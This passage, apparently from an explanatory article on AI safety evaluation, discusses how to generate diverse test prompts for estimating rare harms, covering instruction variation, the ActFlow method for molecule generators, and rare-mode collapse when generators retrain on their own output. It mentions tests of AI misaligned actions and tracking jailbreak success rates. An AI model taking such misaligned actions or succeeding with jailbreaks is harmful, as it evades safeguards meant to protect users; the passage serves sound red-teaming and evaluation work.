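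None of these repairs applies directly to prompts, because prompts aren't numbers with a tail. A tester can fit a tail to the prompts' elicitation probabilities, but this only extrapolates the probabilities and doesn't generate any of the missing prompts.

### Asking for more variety, and filtering the results

When the generator is a language model, the simplest fix is to vary its instructions. In their tests of misaligned actions, Jones and colleagues had the generator write prompts for all 2,835 combinations of field, tone, level of detail and reliance on examples.

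The method adds variety only along the dimensions that the tester lists. If all the prompts are in English, adding more tones won't reveal a failure that occurs only in Welsh. The method also samples every combination equally, so the tester has to measure how often each one occurs in real use before estimating an overall rate. Using several language models as generators may also help, but models trained on similar text could have the same gaps.

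Another option is to have the generator produce many candidates, keep those that a checker finds valid, and retrain the generator on them. Lee, De Santi and colleagues (2026) tested this on molecule generators in *Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery*. They call everything that a generator produces with more than negligible probability its "generable set". This set grows only if the generator produces valid examples near the set's edge, which then become training data for the next round.

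Ordinary sampling rarely produces extreme inputs, because it mostly returns typical examples. Lee and colleagues analysed a simple case with Gaussian distributions, where only a few directions lead from the current set of designs to new valid ones. They found that the chance of sampling a useful example can be exponentially small, even though the generator can produce it. As a separate illustration, a random direction in 20 dimensions has about a 1 in 5,900 chance of lying within 45 degrees of a particular direction, and in 40 dimensions the chance is about 1 in 8.5 million. A filter can't fix this, because it can keep only what the generator has already produced.

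The paper's method, ActFlow, steers the generator towards designs that the checker is uncertain about while keeping it fairly close to what it already does. The table gives the average number of distinct groups of valid designs that each generator produced.

| Generator | Drug-like molecules | Therapeutic peptides | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.9 | 44.3 | 66.5 |
| Retrained on its own unfiltered output | 44.7 | 0 | 63.8 |
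| Retrained on its own filtered output | 89.3 | 59.7 | 49.5 |
| ActFlow | 144.3 | 358.3 | 102.8 |

Filtering helped in two of the three areas, but for proteins the retrained generator covered less than the original. ActFlow had the highest average in every area, although results varied a lot between runs, especially for peptides.

To use this approach for prompts, a tester would need a checker that recognises prompts a person might really send. Software can test whether a molecule is chemically valid, but no comparable test exists for whether a prompt is realistic. A checker trained on past prompts might reject the new kinds the tester is looking for. As with any directed search, the expanded generator's success rate would not measure how often the model does harm in deployment.

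### How rare kinds vanish in retraining

Retraining on generated data can also remove rare kinds of prompts that the first generator had learned. Suppose one prompt in a training set is of a dangerous kind. A generator copies the proportions of that set and writes a new set of the same size, which becomes the training data for the next generator. The first new set has a 37% chance of containing no prompts of the dangerous kind, which would leave later generators no examples to learn from. After six rounds, the chance that the kind has disappeared is about 76%. In the other 24% of cases, dangerous prompts are on average more than four times too common, so the estimated rate of harm would be wrong either way.

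Adding new real data in each round slows the loss, but a rare kind can still fade in a way that simple counts don't show. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators on a mixture of 80% T-shirts and 20% bags. Each round used 128 images, some real and some from the previous round's generator. They tracked the share of images that a classifier labelled as bags and the share that looked at least as typical as the median real bag.

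With 72 real and 56 generated images in each round, the share of typical bags fell to 82% of its original level after six rounds. With random noise also added to the codes behind the generated images, the share fell to 57% of its original level, but the classifier still labelled more than 20% of the images as bags. The noise had made the real-looking bags less typical and turned some T-shirts into images that the classifier counted as bags.

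The team counted a run as a failure if typical bags fell below half their original share. With added noise, 35% of runs failed when they used 72 real images per round, and 8% failed when they used 112. Without noise, 9% failed with 72 real images per round and 42% failed with eight. These training sets were small, and a kind of image that makes up 20% of the data is far more common than the prompts that cause rare harm.

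A prompt generator could deteriorate in the same way if a developer kept retraining it on both user logs and its own output. The share of prompts labelled as jailbreaks might stay at 1 in 1,000 while fewer and fewer of them worked. To detect this, the developer could keep a fixed set of real jailbreaks that worked on an older model and, after each round of retraining, compare how often these and the newly generated jailbreaks succeed on that model.
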